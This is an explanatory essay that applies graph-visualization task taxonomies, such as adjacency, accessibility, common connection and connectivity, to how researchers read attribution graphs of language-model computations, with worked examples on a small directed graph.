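# Graph-reading tasks and the questions researchers ask of attribution graphs

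## Graphs, reading tasks and attribution graphs

In mathematics, a graph is a set of nodes with links that join pairs of them. The nodes can stand for people, airports, proteins, parts of a computer program, or almost anything else. In a directed graph, each link has a start and an end, so a link from A to B does not imply a link from B to A. In a weighted graph, each link has a number called its weight. If weights can be negative, the graph is signed. A path is a chain of links in which each link starts where the previous one ended, and its length is the number of links.

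Two common ways to show a graph on a page are the node-link diagram and the adjacency matrix. A node-link diagram shows nodes as marks, usually dots or boxes, and links as lines between them, with arrowheads if the links have a direction. An adjacency matrix is a table with one row and one column per node, where a filled cell marks a link from the row's node to the column's node (some authors swap rows and columns). If the graph is weighted, the cell holds the link's weight.

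Suppose A links to B and C, which both link to D. A node-link diagram shows this as a diamond, and a matrix shows it as a table of sixteen cells with four filled. To check whether A links directly to D, a reader of the matrix looks at one cell and finds it empty. To check whether any path leads from A to D, the same reader has to go along row A to find B, then along row B to find D, whereas a reader of the diagram follows two lines. The two pictures hold the same information but make different questions easy to answer, so which is better depends on the task.

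A task taxonomy is an ordered list of the kinds of question a reader may ask about a visualization. A 2006 taxonomy for graphs includes four kinds about how nodes connect: adjacency, accessibility, common connection and connectivity.

Such a taxonomy helps designers, who cannot foresee every question but can make sure the screen offers some support for each kind. For instance, if readers will often want a node's neighbours, clicking on the node should probably highlight them. The taxonomy also helps evaluators, who can test only a handful of questions, generalize from their results. Suppose people using a diagram answer "which airports have a direct flight to Oslo?" quickly and correctly. If that question is representative of questions about a node's neighbours, the result should also apply to "who are Anna's friends?" and many other untested questions. How widely the result applies depends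 on how well the taxonomy groups questions. If two questions in the same category require quite different work, a result for one is weak evidence about the other.

Attribution graphs are fairly new and hard to read. Each is a directed, weighted graph of how input tokens (words or pieces of words) and active features contributed to a language model's output on one prompt. A feature is a unit, learned from the model's activations, that tends to respond to one recognizable thing, such as mentions of Copenhagen. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, set out the version that most later work follows. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for making the graphs and an interactive viewer on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research. By August 2025 users had generated more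 than 7,000 graphs there, according to a joint post from five organizations by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from its long-term programme of taking models apart into components and towards work with nearer-term uses in safety.

### How an attribution graph is made

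An attribution graph describes how a model responds to a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, used the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which a model should complete with "Denmark". Lindsey and colleagues describe such graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model got from 57 + 39 to its answer, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds two numbers in general.

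A transformer, the usual type of language model, splits the prompt into tokens and keeps a long list of numbers for each token position. It passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model gives every candidate next token a score, called its logit.

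The MLPs are the hard part to read because their units, called neurons, often respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, which they call a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the MLPs' output using features. Each feature takes the numbers at one layer as input and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The training penalizes both reproduction errors and feature activity, so only a few of the millions of features are active at any given token. Their largest transcoder for a small 18-layer research model has 10 million features, of which an average of 88 are active per token. Their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active per token.

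Replacing the MLPs with the features yields the replacement model, an imperfect copy of the original. On a varied set of test prompts, from which researchers had removed those that were too easy, the best copy of the 18-layer model picked the same next token as the original only half the time. Researchers therefore correct the copy for the prompt under study. At each layer and position, they add back whatever the features failed to reproduce. They also hold attention and normalization fixed, which means the copy reuses values from the original model's run on this prompt instead of recomputing them. For attention, these values record how much each position drew on each other position; for normalization, they set how the numbers are rescaled between layers. After these corrections, the copy gives exactly the original's output on this prompt, but it may not use the same mechanism. Researchers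 test this by changing a feature's activity in the original model and checking whether the predicted effects follow.

Holding attention fixed comes at a price, since the graph then cannot show why the model attended where it did. The gain is that the direct effect of one feature on another becomes linear. Nothing remains between the output of the one and the input of the other except additions and multiplications by constants, so it is possible to say exactly how much of the second feature's input came from the first. This is what the links record. For a source node $s$ and a target node $t$, the link weight is

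$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source (how strongly it responds on this prompt) and $w_{s \to t}$ is the connection weight (how much one unit of activation in the source adds to the input of the target). The connection weight takes in every direct route between the two, both the straight route up through the layers at one position and the routes by which attention carries information from one position to another. A single link can therefore stand for a good many routes through the original model. What it leaves out is any route through a third feature. Effects of that sort appear as paths of two or more links.

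Because everything is linear, the input to a feature is simply the sum of its incoming links:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

The feature becomes active if this sum exceeds a threshold. Suppose a feature has three sources. The first has activation 4 and connection weight 0.5, which gives a link of 2. The second has activation 10 and weight 0.1, for a link of 1. The third has activation 3 and weight −0.4, for a link of −1.2. The input is 1.8, so the feature is active if the threshold is 1. The second source is the most active but has the smallest link in absolute value, so a highly active source does not necessarily have a strong link. The size of a link also does not predict the effect of removing its source. Removing the second source would lower the input to 0.8 and make the feature inactive, even though that source supplied only 1 of the total.

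The finished graph has four types of node. A feature node stands for one feature at one token position, so the same feature active on two tokens makes two nodes. A token embedding node stands for a token of the prompt as it enters the model. An output node stands for a candidate next token, and an error node stands for a part of the model's activity that the features did not reproduce. Links start at feature, embedding and error nodes and end at feature and output nodes. They run only from earlier layers to later ones, and from a position to itself or a later position, so the graph has no loops.

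In practice, a program builds the adjacency matrix before drawing the graph. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe how the open-source library *circuit-tracer* fills the matrix. One backward pass through the model, the kind of calculation used to find gradients in training, gives all the incoming links of one target node. The library repeats this for each feature and output node. By default, it includes only the ten most likely next tokens as outputs, or fewer if fewer make up 95 percent of the probability.

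### Size and layout

The full matrix is too big to look at. Ameisen and colleagues report that even short prompts can produce millions of links. They prune the graph by removing nodes and links that have little influence on the output. Their usual settings cut the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of links by a factor of about 500. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, though one short prompt came down to 55 nodes. A pruned graph with 300 nodes and 20,000 links, for example, would have an average of about 67 incoming links per node, which is very dense for a node-link diagram.

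Attribution graphs are usually drawn as node-link diagrams, with token position running across the page and model layer running upward, so the prompt lies along the bottom and the candidate outputs sit at the top. Each feature belongs to a particular layer and token position, which fixes where its mark goes. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes the same of its own version. In many other node-link diagrams, position has no meaning, and a layout program places the marks to keep the lines tidy. In an attribution graph, a reader can tell before looking at any links that a node's inputs must lie below it, either directly or to the left.

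The drawback is crowding, since dozens of features may share one layer and one position, and long prompts make it worse. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, introduced a switch on Neuronpedia that spreads out the tokens of longer prompts and lets the reader scroll sideways. Published papers mostly avoid crowding by using simplified diagrams, in which a box stands for a group of similar features. These diagrams can look like small attribution graphs without following the same layout rules. Ameisen and colleagues warn that in the diagrams showing their intervention results, a box's position need not correspond to a token position.

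The viewer includes several panels as well as the drawing of the graph. When a user clicks on a node, a side panel lists the nodes that contribute most to it and the nodes it contributes most to. Another panel shows example texts on which the feature responds, which users rely on to name it, and a third holds the nodes the user has pinned. The list of strongest inputs amounts to one row of the adjacency matrix (with targets as rows), sorted by weight. So a researcher who says they read something off the graph may have read it off a list, which matters when judging how hard the reading was.

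### What the nodes are

The nodes of an attribution graph can be different kinds of features, and the choice changes the shape of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues compared their cross-layer features with features from per-layer transcoders, each of which reproduces the MLP of a single layer. On the Copenhagen prompt, the per-layer graph contained a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph collapsed this path into features at the first layer. For a capital-city analogy, the average path length from prompt to output was 3.7 with per-layer features and 2.3 with cross-layer features. The shorter paths are easier to follow. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other up through the layers, and if the original model does that too, the cross-layer graph doesn't show it. The number of steps between two nodes therefore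 depends on the transcoder as well as the model.

In 2026 some researchers went back to neurons, the model's built-in units. Critics had argued that a single neuron may respond to many unrelated inputs, and that explaining anything would take too many neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the second objection on sentence openings such as "The parents", where the verb should be "are" and not "is". They ranked the neurons of the open model Llama 3.1 8B by estimated effect on that choice, kept the top ones, set the others to their average values, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. About 100 neurons were enough to control the behaviour and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores, as few as with learned features. Neurons had done worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers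 had looked at the output of the whole MLP. Measuring each neuron's own activation, one step earlier, made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

Ameisen and colleagues found neurons to be clearly inferior to both kinds of transcoder, but they selected neurons by how strongly the neurons fired. Ranking neurons by their effect on the output is probably a fairer test for explaining an output, though sentence templates with one missing verb are an easy case.

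The objection that neurons fire for unrelated inputs has also weakened. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron fires for a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it pushes the model towards "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

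It is less clear how many neurons a graph would need for a large model. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the expert layers of one Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9 percent. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model must keep on each token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number of neurons kept rose about twentyfold. The number matters more than the share to someone who has to read the graph. However, these neurons are needed for predicting text of every sort, and a graph of one output can leave most of them out.

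Using neurons instead of features reduces the number of node types in a graph. The graphs in *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) have input tokens, neurons and output nodes. They have no error nodes because neurons are parts of the model itself, not an approximation to it. Neuronpedia, by contrast, can now generate graphs with an extra type of node for attention. It draws these nodes as triangles and features as circles.

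Whichever nodes they choose, researchers still have to interpret the graph to make a claim about the model. *ADAG* describes this step in earlier work as ad hoc human interpretation and tries to automate it, while *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* leaves it to human experts. Neither paper describes in much detail how people read the graph. Someone who reports that a model used one fact to get to another may have listed the inputs of a single node, followed links back to the prompt, or looked for a node that several routes share. Visualization researchers treat these as different tasks, and a display that works well for one may work badly for another. Which of these tasks are researchers doing when they read an attribution graph?

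## The 2006 task taxonomy and its four topology tasks

Exact definitions are needed to tell these tasks apart. Lee, Plaisant and colleagues (2006) provided a set in *Task Taxonomy for Graph Visualization*. Researchers still draw on the taxonomy; *Visualization Tasks for Unlabelled Graphs* (2025), for example, lists it among its sources. Lee, Plaisant and colleagues wrote it because few graph displays had been tested with real users, and most existing tests used questions from a single field.

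### How the list was made

Lee and colleagues began with questions people ask about particular subjects, such as food webs, bibliographies and class assignments. They built on a task list for trees from a 2003 visualization contest and added tasks from earlier user studies. To find out what these questions had in common, they used the list of basic operations in *Low-Level Components of Analytic Activity in Information Visualization* (Amar, Eagan and Stasko, 2005).

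Amar and colleagues had collected 196 questions that students wrote about five tables of data, covering breakfast cereals, cars, films, mutual funds and grocery surveys. They grouped similar questions and refined the groups into ten operations. "What Kellogg's cereals have high fiber?" is a filter, because the reader keeps the items that meet a condition. Larger questions combine operations. To rank cereal makers by average fat content, a reader computes the averages and then sorts them.

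The list has known weaknesses. The students had seen the software before they wrote their questions, and they asked many questions about correlations even though the instructions told them not to ask only about those. Amar and colleagues suspect that the scatterplots in one of the programs prompted this, and they think professional analysts might add operations. The data were also in tables, so nobody had to follow links between items.

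Lee and colleagues noticed that their graph tasks looked like combinations of the ten operations, applied to nodes, links, paths and other parts of a graph. Where a task did not fit, they added a new kind of object or a new operation. The first ten rows below come from Amar and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues added the last three.

| Operation | What the reader does | Example on a graph |
|---|---|---|
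| Retrieve value | Reads an attribute of given items | Read a node's name |
| Filter | Keeps items that meet a condition | Keep only links that leave a node |
| Compute derived value | Works out a number for a set of items | Count a node's neighbours |
| Find extremum | Finds the highest or lowest value | Find the node with the most links |
| Sort | Ranks items | Order nodes by number of links |
| Determine range | Finds the span of values | Find the smallest and largest link weights |
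| Characterize distribution | Describes how values spread | See whether most weights are small |
| Find anomalies | Looks for unexpected values | Spot a node with unusually many links |
| Cluster | Groups items with similar values | Group people of similar age |
| Correlate | Looks for a relation between two attributes | Compare people's ages and numbers of friends |
| Find adjacent nodes | Finds the nodes linked to a given node | Find someone's friends |
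| Scan | Reviews many items quickly | Look for a foreign-sounding name |
| Set operation | Combines sets of nodes | Keep the nodes that two sets share |

Scanning differs from retrieving values because the reader does not have to read each value exactly. Someone looking for "Robin Williams" can skip any name that does not start with R and stop after finding the right one.

### Adjacency and accessibility

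A small graph is enough to try out all four topology tasks, which concern how nodes connect. It has the form of an attribution graph without weights. Its input tokens are *a*, *b* and *c*, its features are *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*, and its output is *y*.

| Node | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | none | *p* |
| *b* | none | *p*, *q* |
| *c* | none | *r* |
| *p* | *a*, *b* | *s* |
| *q* | *b* | *s*, *y* |
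| *r* | *c* | *y* |
| *s* | *p*, *q* | *y* |
| *y* | *q*, *r*, *s* | none |

In an adjacency task, the reader finds the nodes linked directly to a given node, counts them, or finds the node with the most neighbours. One example from Lee and colleagues is to name Eric's direct friends. The reader finds Eric, finds the adjacent nodes and reads their names. Another example is to count the kinds of organism that golden eagles eat. This takes an extra step, which is to exclude any links from the eagle's node to animals that eat eagles. Lee and colleagues treat direction as an attribute of a link, so they describe this step as filtering links.

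In the small graph, the inputs of *s* are *p* and *q*. A reader who forgets the filter will also include *y*, which is an output. Direction also changes which node has the most neighbours. If we ignore it, *p*, *q*, *s* and *y* tie with three each, but *y* alone has the most inputs, and *b* and *q* tie for the most outputs.

In an accessibility task, the reader finds all the nodes that can be reached from a given node, directly or through other nodes, sometimes within a maximum distance. Lee and colleagues give the example of your friends, your friends' friends, and so on. They treat the task as repeated adjacency, in which the reader finds the adjacent nodes, then the nodes adjacent to those, until no new ones appear. To find the cities reachable from Seoul with at most one change of planes, the reader does the adjacency step twice, following only outgoing flights each time.

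In a directed graph, this becomes two tasks. A backward search finds everything that could have contributed to a node. Starting from *s*, the first round finds *p* and *q*. The second finds *a* and *b* through *p*, and *b* again through *q*. Neither token has inputs, so the search ends with *a* and *b* as the tokens that reach *s*. A forward search finds everything a node could affect, which for *a* is *p*, *s* and *y*. Lee (2006) gave users separate tasks for incoming and outgoing links in *Interactive Visualizations for Trees and Graphs*, a dissertation that includes a version of the taxonomy.

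The reader has to apply the direction filter in every round. If someone searches from *s* and ignores direction, the first round includes *y*, the second adds *r* from *y*, and the third adds *c* from *r*. So *c* appears to be accessible from *s*, although no directed path joins them either way. Lee describes the same problem in TreePlus, a program that redraws a graph as a tree. Starting from the rat in a food web, the program can produce the path rat–mongoose–plants, which is not a food chain because the mongoose eats both the rat and the plants.

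Some users made similar mistakes in a five-person usability test of TreePlus. Two ignored link directions when looking for a shortest path. Two looked only at direct neighbours when Lee asked whether one node was accessible from another. Three listed only the nodes exactly two links away when the question was about all nodes within two links. In a backward search from *y*, this last mistake would mean answering *b*, *c* and *p* and leaving out *q*, *r* and *s*. Five people are too few to show how common these errors are, but the test shows that a reader can know how to find neighbours and still get accessibility wrong.

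### Common connection

In a common-connection task, the reader looks for the nodes connected to every node in a given set. Lee and colleagues use the example of finding everyone who knows both John and Jack. The reader finds John's neighbours and Jack's neighbours, then keeps the people in both sets. In the small graph, *a* feeds only *p*, while *b* feeds *p* and *q*, so *p* is the node fed by both.

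Friendship usually runs both ways, so the example with John and Jack doesn't show how direction matters. In a directed graph, two nodes can share a target that both feed or a source that feeds both. For example, the features *p* and *q* both feed *s*, and *b* feeds both of them. A reader who ignores direction will list *b* and *s* together as the nodes connected to both features, which mixes two different relations. A node can also lie between the two given nodes, as an output of one and an input of the other, as *p* and *q* each do between *b* and *s*.

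The definition covers only direct links, so the tokens *a* and *c* have no common connection, even though both reach *y*. To find the nodes that both tokens influence, a reader has to search forward from each token and intersect the results, which are {*p*, *s*, *y*} and {*r*, *y*}. The operations of Lee and colleagues can express this task, but their list doesn't include it.

Later authors have not always kept to the definition. *GuidelineExplorer* (2024), which uses the same four categories, describes common connection as finding nodes "connected to each other". In the small graph, *q*, *s* and *y* fit that description because every pair is linked. Lee and colleagues would call such a set a clique, a kind of cluster, and they class finding clusters as a connectivity task. Anyone using a reported result for "common connection" should therefore check what question the participants answered.

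The category is also less standard than the others. *Network Visualization by Semantic Substrates* (Shneiderman and Aris, 2006), from the same University of Maryland laboratory, lists 14 basic network tasks. They include finding nodes at distance 1, 2 or 3, identifying clusters and finding shortest paths, but none involves shared neighbours. Shneiderman and Aris say the list is only a start.

### Connectivity

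Connectivity covers finding the shortest path between two nodes and identifying clusters, connected components, bridges and articulation points. A cluster is a part of the graph whose nodes have many links among themselves. A connected component is a piece of the graph with no links to the rest. A bridge is a link whose removal splits the graph, and an articulation point is a node whose removal does the same.

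Lee and colleagues illustrate the shortest-path task with the example of flying from Seoul to Athens. The reader repeatedly finds adjacent nodes in a breadth-first manner, checking every node one link away before any node two links away. To get from *b* to *y*, the reader finds *p* and *q* in the first round, then *s* and *y* in the second. The search reaches *y* through *q*, so the shortest path is *b* → *q* → *y*. A reader who followed a single route to its end might instead find *b* → *p* → *s* → *y*, which is one link longer. Shneiderman and Aris point out that in a directed network the shortest path has to follow the direction of the links from the start node to the end node, so there is no path here from *y* to *b*.

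For weighted links, Lee and colleagues define the shortest path as the one with the smallest sum of weights. That works when the weights are distances or costs. In an attribution graph, a large positive weight means a large contribution, so the same rule would favour paths made of weak links.

Bridges and articulation points change more when links have a direction. If direction is ignored, the small graph is a single component with three articulation points: *p*, *r* and *y*. Removing *p*, for instance, leaves *a* with no links. Removing *s* does not split the graph, because *a* is still joined to *y* through *p*, *b* and *q*, but this route goes backwards along the link from *b* to *p*. The only directed path from *a* to *y* is *a* → *p* → *s* → *y*, so removing either *p* or *s* cuts *a* off from the output. A reader who looked only for articulation points would miss *s*. The token *b*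 has three directed paths to *y*, and no single intermediate node lies on all of them.

Bridges have the same problem. If we ignore direction, the bridges are *a* → *p*, *c* → *r* and *r* → *y*. The link *p* → *s* is not a bridge, even though *a* cannot reach *y* without it.

For a directed graph, it is more useful to ask which nodes lie on every path from a chosen start to a chosen end. Lee and colleagues do not list this question, but ecologists were already asking it of food webs. In *Who dominates whom in the ecosystem?*, Allesina and Bodini (2004) say that one node dominates another if all the energy reaching the second has to pass through the first. They studied 13 food webs, adding a node to each for the outside environment, which feeds the species at the bottom. About 24 percent of the 969 nodes had at least one other species whose loss would cut off their energy. In a grassland web,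 removing the grass *Elymus repens* would cut off eight other nodes.

Whether a node is a bottleneck for *y* depends on where the paths start, as Allesina and Bodini note when they discuss where to attach the outside environment. With *a* as the start, *p* and *s* both dominate *y*. If a new node fed all three tokens and the paths started there, no feature would dominate *y*, because paths could still reach it through *b* or *c*.

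### Attributes, browsing and overviews

Lee and colleagues' other tasks concern attributes, browsing and overviews. In an attribute-based task, the reader may look for nodes with a certain property, neighbours joined by a certain type of link, or the link with the largest value. Suppose each link in a food web shows what share of an animal's diet a food makes up. To find the American crow's main food, the reader finds the crow, finds its neighbours, picks the link with the largest value and reads the name at the other end.

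"Which node contributed most to this feature?" is also an adjacency task, with an added comparison of weights. On a dense attribution graph, this question is usually more useful than asking for all the neighbours, and readers can answer it directly from the viewer's sorted list of inputs.

Browsing tasks include following a given path, such as the flow of energy from grass to a rabbit, then to a carnivore that eats the rabbit, then to a second carnivore that eats the first. At each step, the reader knows what to look for and only has to spot it among the neighbours. Finding a path is harder because the reader doesn't know which node comes next. A researcher may have had to find a path to explain a model's output, but someone checking the published explanation can follow that path.

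The other browsing task is to return to a node seen earlier. After following *a* → *p* → *s* → *y*, a reader might go back to *p* to see what else feeds it, and find *b*. Overview tasks involve making quick estimates, such as the size of a social network, and looking for patterns and outliers. Lee and colleagues say that a good estimate can matter more than an exact answer, and that some layouts make clusters or separate components easy to see.

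The 2006 taxonomy leaves several higher-level tasks outside its main list. These include comparing graphs, for example to find what two food webs have in common or where they conflict, and deciding whether two nodes stand for the same thing, as when an author appears twice in a co-authorship graph under different spellings. They also include naming a group, choosing a representative of a cluster and describing how a graph has changed over time. Readers of attribution graphs often do some of these tasks first, when they name features and decide which ones belong together. A box in a simplified diagram may be a group formed this way. Grouping the features differently can change the answer to "what feeds this box?" even though the underlying links are the same.

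### Are complex tasks sequences of simple ones?

Lee and colleagues conclude that all complex graph tasks can be seen as series of low-level tasks. If readers work this way, a study of a few simple tasks gives some evidence about many complex ones. *A User Study on Hybrid Graph Visualizations* (2021) relies on this reasoning, using representative tasks on the grounds that more complex tasks include them as subroutines.

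The claim is partly true by construction, since Lee and colleagues added an operation or an object whenever they could not break a task down. They also use a step for locating a node, called "find", which is not one of the thirteen operations. They explain that a search box may do this for the reader and that a user study might leave it out. The gap is small, but finding one label among hundreds can take longer than the rest of the task.

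"Find adjacent nodes" can also take more than one simple step. Amar and colleagues discuss which actors have co-starred with Julia Roberts. In a table of films, the reader filters for Roberts's films and then reads off the other actors. In a graph that links actors to films, the reader goes from Roberts to her films and then from those films to the other actors. The same operation also involves different work in a matrix than in a node-link diagram.

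The breakdown of accessibility is a sound procedure, but it leaves out the need to remember which nodes the search has already reached and which still need checking. Even in the backward search from *s*, the token *b* turns up twice, and the reader has to recognize it the second time. With hundreds of nodes, keeping track of them could well be harder than finding neighbours. To find a shortest path, the reader also has to remember how each node was reached.

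The claim is weakest for the remaining connectivity tasks. For clusters, components, bridges and articulation points, the breakdown has only one step, scanning the graph for them, which restates the task without explaining how a reader recognizes the answer. The task can be broken into smaller steps. To find what cuts *a* off from *y*, a reader could remove each of the four features in turn and search forward from *a* each time, or list all the paths and keep the nodes they share. Few people would do this by hand on a large graph. They would look for a narrow place in the drawing, which depends heavily on the layout, or let a program compute the answer.

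Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a task may break down in several ways and that they give only one. For the common connection of *a* and *b*, a reader could find the single output of *a* and check whether *b* also feeds it, without listing the outputs of *b*. A reader could also find the shortest path from *b* to *y* by comparing the outputs of *b* (*p* and *q*) with the inputs of *y* (*q*, *r* and *s*). Both include *q*, so the path runs through *q*, and no breadth-first search is needed. These are the steps of a common-connection task, so the same work can fall under two categories. Other researchers also divide the tasks differently. *A User Study on Hybrid Graph Visualizations* describes its connectivity task as retrieving values, computing a derived value and filtering, with no step for finding neighbours.

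Readers can also use a display differently from how its designers expect. In a later experiment, Lee asked 28 people which of a person's email contacts was in touch with the most of that person's other contacts. One display drew all the links, and Lee expected people to use them to spot the best-connected contact. Many instead highlighted one contact at a time to see its neighbours. Lee suspects they had lost confidence in the drawn links after struggling with cluttered graphs in earlier tasks.

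This makes connectivity an awkward category for predicting how well people will do a task. Finding a shortest path by stepping through neighbours is more like an accessibility task than like spotting a cluster. A display that highlights neighbours well may help people find a path but do little to help them spot a cluster, even though both are connectivity tasks.

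## Later taxonomies: purpose, groups, biological pathways and unlabeled graphs

The 2006 taxonomy sorts tasks by what a reader looks for in a graph and leaves out why the reader wants it. Brehmer and Munzner (2013), in *A Multi-Level Typology of Abstract Visualization Tasks*, give the example of someone who wants to show her colleagues the path between two nodes of a large tree. By the 2006 definitions, this is a connectivity task, specifically finding a shortest path. That description omits her plan to present the path to other people. It is also the same whether she uses SpaceTree, which hides the branches she has not selected, or TreeJuxtaposer, which rearranges the tree to keep the important areas visible.

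### Why, how and what

Brehmer and Munzner therefore describe each task by why someone does it, how they do it and what they do it on. They drew on thirty earlier classifications and found that those listing small steps usually covered how people do a task, while those listing broad goals covered why.

The "why" has three levels. The top level is the overall purpose, which can be to present information, discover something, enjoy looking, or produce something new, such as a set of labels. The middle level is the kind of search, which depends on what the reader knows at the start.

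| Search | Knows the target? | Knows where it is? | Example on an attribution graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Yes | Yes | Go to the most likely output, at the top of the drawing |
| Locate | Yes | No | Find one particular feature somewhere in the graph |
| Browse | No | Yes | Find the strongest input in one node's list |
| Explore | No | No | Look over the whole graph for anything odd |

At the bottom level, after finding the targets, the reader identifies one, compares several or summarizes them all.

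The "how" covers methods such as selecting, filtering, grouping and annotating. The "what" is the task's input and output. Brehmer and Munzner leave the vocabulary for inputs and outputs open, so they can be described as the nodes, links and paths of the 2006 taxonomy.

Because each task has an output, tasks can form a chain. One of their examples is Overview, a program for sorting large document collections. It computes clusters of similar documents, and the user explores the clusters to find interesting ones and then tags them. Naming features, grouping them and then looking for a path between groups is a similar chain. If a name is wrong, even a perfect path search can support a false conclusion.

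Brehmer and Munzner demonstrated the scheme on a few examples of their own. These examples show that it can describe tasks, but not that two analysts would describe the same task the same way.

### Tasks on groups

Lee and colleagues defined a group as a set of related nodes, but their main list has no tasks that treat a group as a unit. Saket, Simonetto and Kobourov (2014) added 29 such tasks in *Group-Level Graph Visualization Taxonomy*. They found these tasks by interviewing experts and studying how people use three techniques for drawing groups, and sorted them by the information a reader needs.

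| Class | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Group only | 14 | Find the shortest path between two groups |
| Group and nodes | 5 | Find the group with the most nodes |
| Group and links | 5 | Find the most densely connected group |
| Group and whole network | 5 | Find the group that contains the node with the most links |

Many of these are the 2006 tasks applied to groups instead of individual nodes. Saket and colleagues build what they call a metagraph by treating each group as a single node and joining two groups if any member of one is linked to a member of the other. In their courier example, the ordinary graph shows that the best route for a parcel from the United States to India goes through the United Kingdom and Italy. The metagraph shows that every parcel from North America to Asia has to go through Europe.

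A metagraph can also contain paths that the original graph does not. In the small graph from the previous section, the token *c* feeds *r*, and the feature *p* feeds *s*. If a reader puts *p* and *r* in one group, the metagraph has a path from *c* through the group to *s*. This path is false because *c* reaches only *r* and *y* in the original graph. The problem matters for any simplified diagram whose boxes stand for several features, but Saket and colleagues do not raise it. They say they assume that groups never overlap, and that overlapping groups would probably need more tasks. Groups could overlap, for example, if a feature played two roles on a prompt.

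Grouping also makes some questions harder. In *A Task Taxonomy for Edge and Trail Bundling*, Wallinger and Kobourov (2026) examine a related technique, bundling, which draws similar links close together so they merge into a thick band. They found 444 mentions of tasks in 49 papers. Papers often discussed finding or comparing bundles, but none discussed comparing two individual links or describing one in detail. They conclude that bundling helps with questions about bundles and hinders questions about single links. The missing mentions are weak evidence, since people who propose a technique tend to write about what it does well, but the conclusion is plausible because merged lines are hard to tell apart.

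### Biological pathways

Among these schemes, the closest precedent for attribution graphs comes from biology. A pathway diagram shows a chain of interactions in a cell, with genes, proteins and other molecules as nodes. Most pathways are directed and describe causes and effects. A link can represent either an increase or a decrease in its target's activity.

For *A taxonomy of visualization tasks for the analysis of biological pathway data*, Murray, McGee and Forbes (2017) interviewed seven people who work with pathway data, from a master's student to a distinguished professor. The open-ended interviews covered how each person does research and what software they would find useful. Murray and colleagues wanted to start from these needs, whereas an earlier study had started by asking experts to evaluate existing programs. Their taxonomy has eleven tasks in three categories. The last column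 of the table below adds the nearest equivalent for an attribution graph.

| Category | Task | Example from biology | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Read attributes | Find all genes with raised activity | Find the most active features |
| Attribute | Compare | Compare a pathway with its counterpart in another species | Compare the graphs of two prompts |
| Attribute | Provenance | Find the studies behind a link | Check the example texts behind a feature's name |
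| Attribute | Uncertainty | See which parts have the strongest evidence | See how much input comes from error nodes |
| Relationship | Read link attributes | Find all movements of molecules within the cell | Find all negative links |
| Relationship | Direction | Find the products of a reaction | Find a feature's outputs |
| Relationship | Grouping | Expand a module to show its members | Open a group to show its features |
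| Relationship | Causality | Find the genes that a change in one gene may affect | Find what changes if a feature is switched off |
| Relationship | Feedback | Find possible feedback loops | None, since the graph has no loops |
| Modification | Annotate | Make a personal version of a pathway | Name features and pin chosen nodes |
| Modification | Curate | Correct errors in the data | Correct a misleading name |

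Causality is a more important addition than direction, which the 2006 taxonomy already includes as a filter on links. Murray and colleagues point out that Lee and colleagues' attribute tasks concern fixed values, so none of them covers how a change in one node spreads to others. Biologists need such a task because a gene often has many regulators, some raising its activity and others lowering it.

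The small graph illustrates the difference if we read it as a pathway in which *b* affects *s* through both *p* and *q*. Suppose a one-unit rise in *b* raises *p* by 2 and *q* by 1, and that each unit of *p* raises *s* by 1 while each unit of *q* lowers *s* by 3. The route through *p* then adds 2 to *s* and the route through *q* subtracts 3, so *s* falls by 1. An accessibility search finds only that *b* reaches *s*, and a reader who stopped at the route through *p* would wrongly conclude that *b* raises *s*.

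An attribution graph has no feedback loops, but grouping its features can make it look as if it does. Suppose a group contains an early feature and a late one. If a feature outside the group takes input from the early one and feeds the late one, the simplified diagram will show the group and the outside feature feeding each other. A biologist would naturally read this as a feedback loop.

Biologists also use links to groups in a different sense from Saket and colleagues. In BioPAX, a common file format for pathways, a reaction can have a "next step" link to an entire pathway with thousands of nodes. Murray and colleagues stress that this is not the same as a link to each of those nodes. In a metagraph, by contrast, a link to a group means that at least one member has a link. Readers of a simplified attribution graph need to know which meaning an arrow into a box has.

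Provenance and uncertainty concern how far to trust the graph, which no path search can settle. Most of the interviewees were concerned about provenance. A link in a pathway may rest on several publications that disagree or that used different tissues or species. In an attribution graph, a program computes every link, so the doubts are instead about the names people give to features, the error nodes, and whether the replacement model works like the original. Murray and colleagues add that uncertainty changes as a researcher filters a pathway and adds outside data. Pruning an attribution graph and grouping its features could also change the uncertainty, even though each step makes the graph look tidier.

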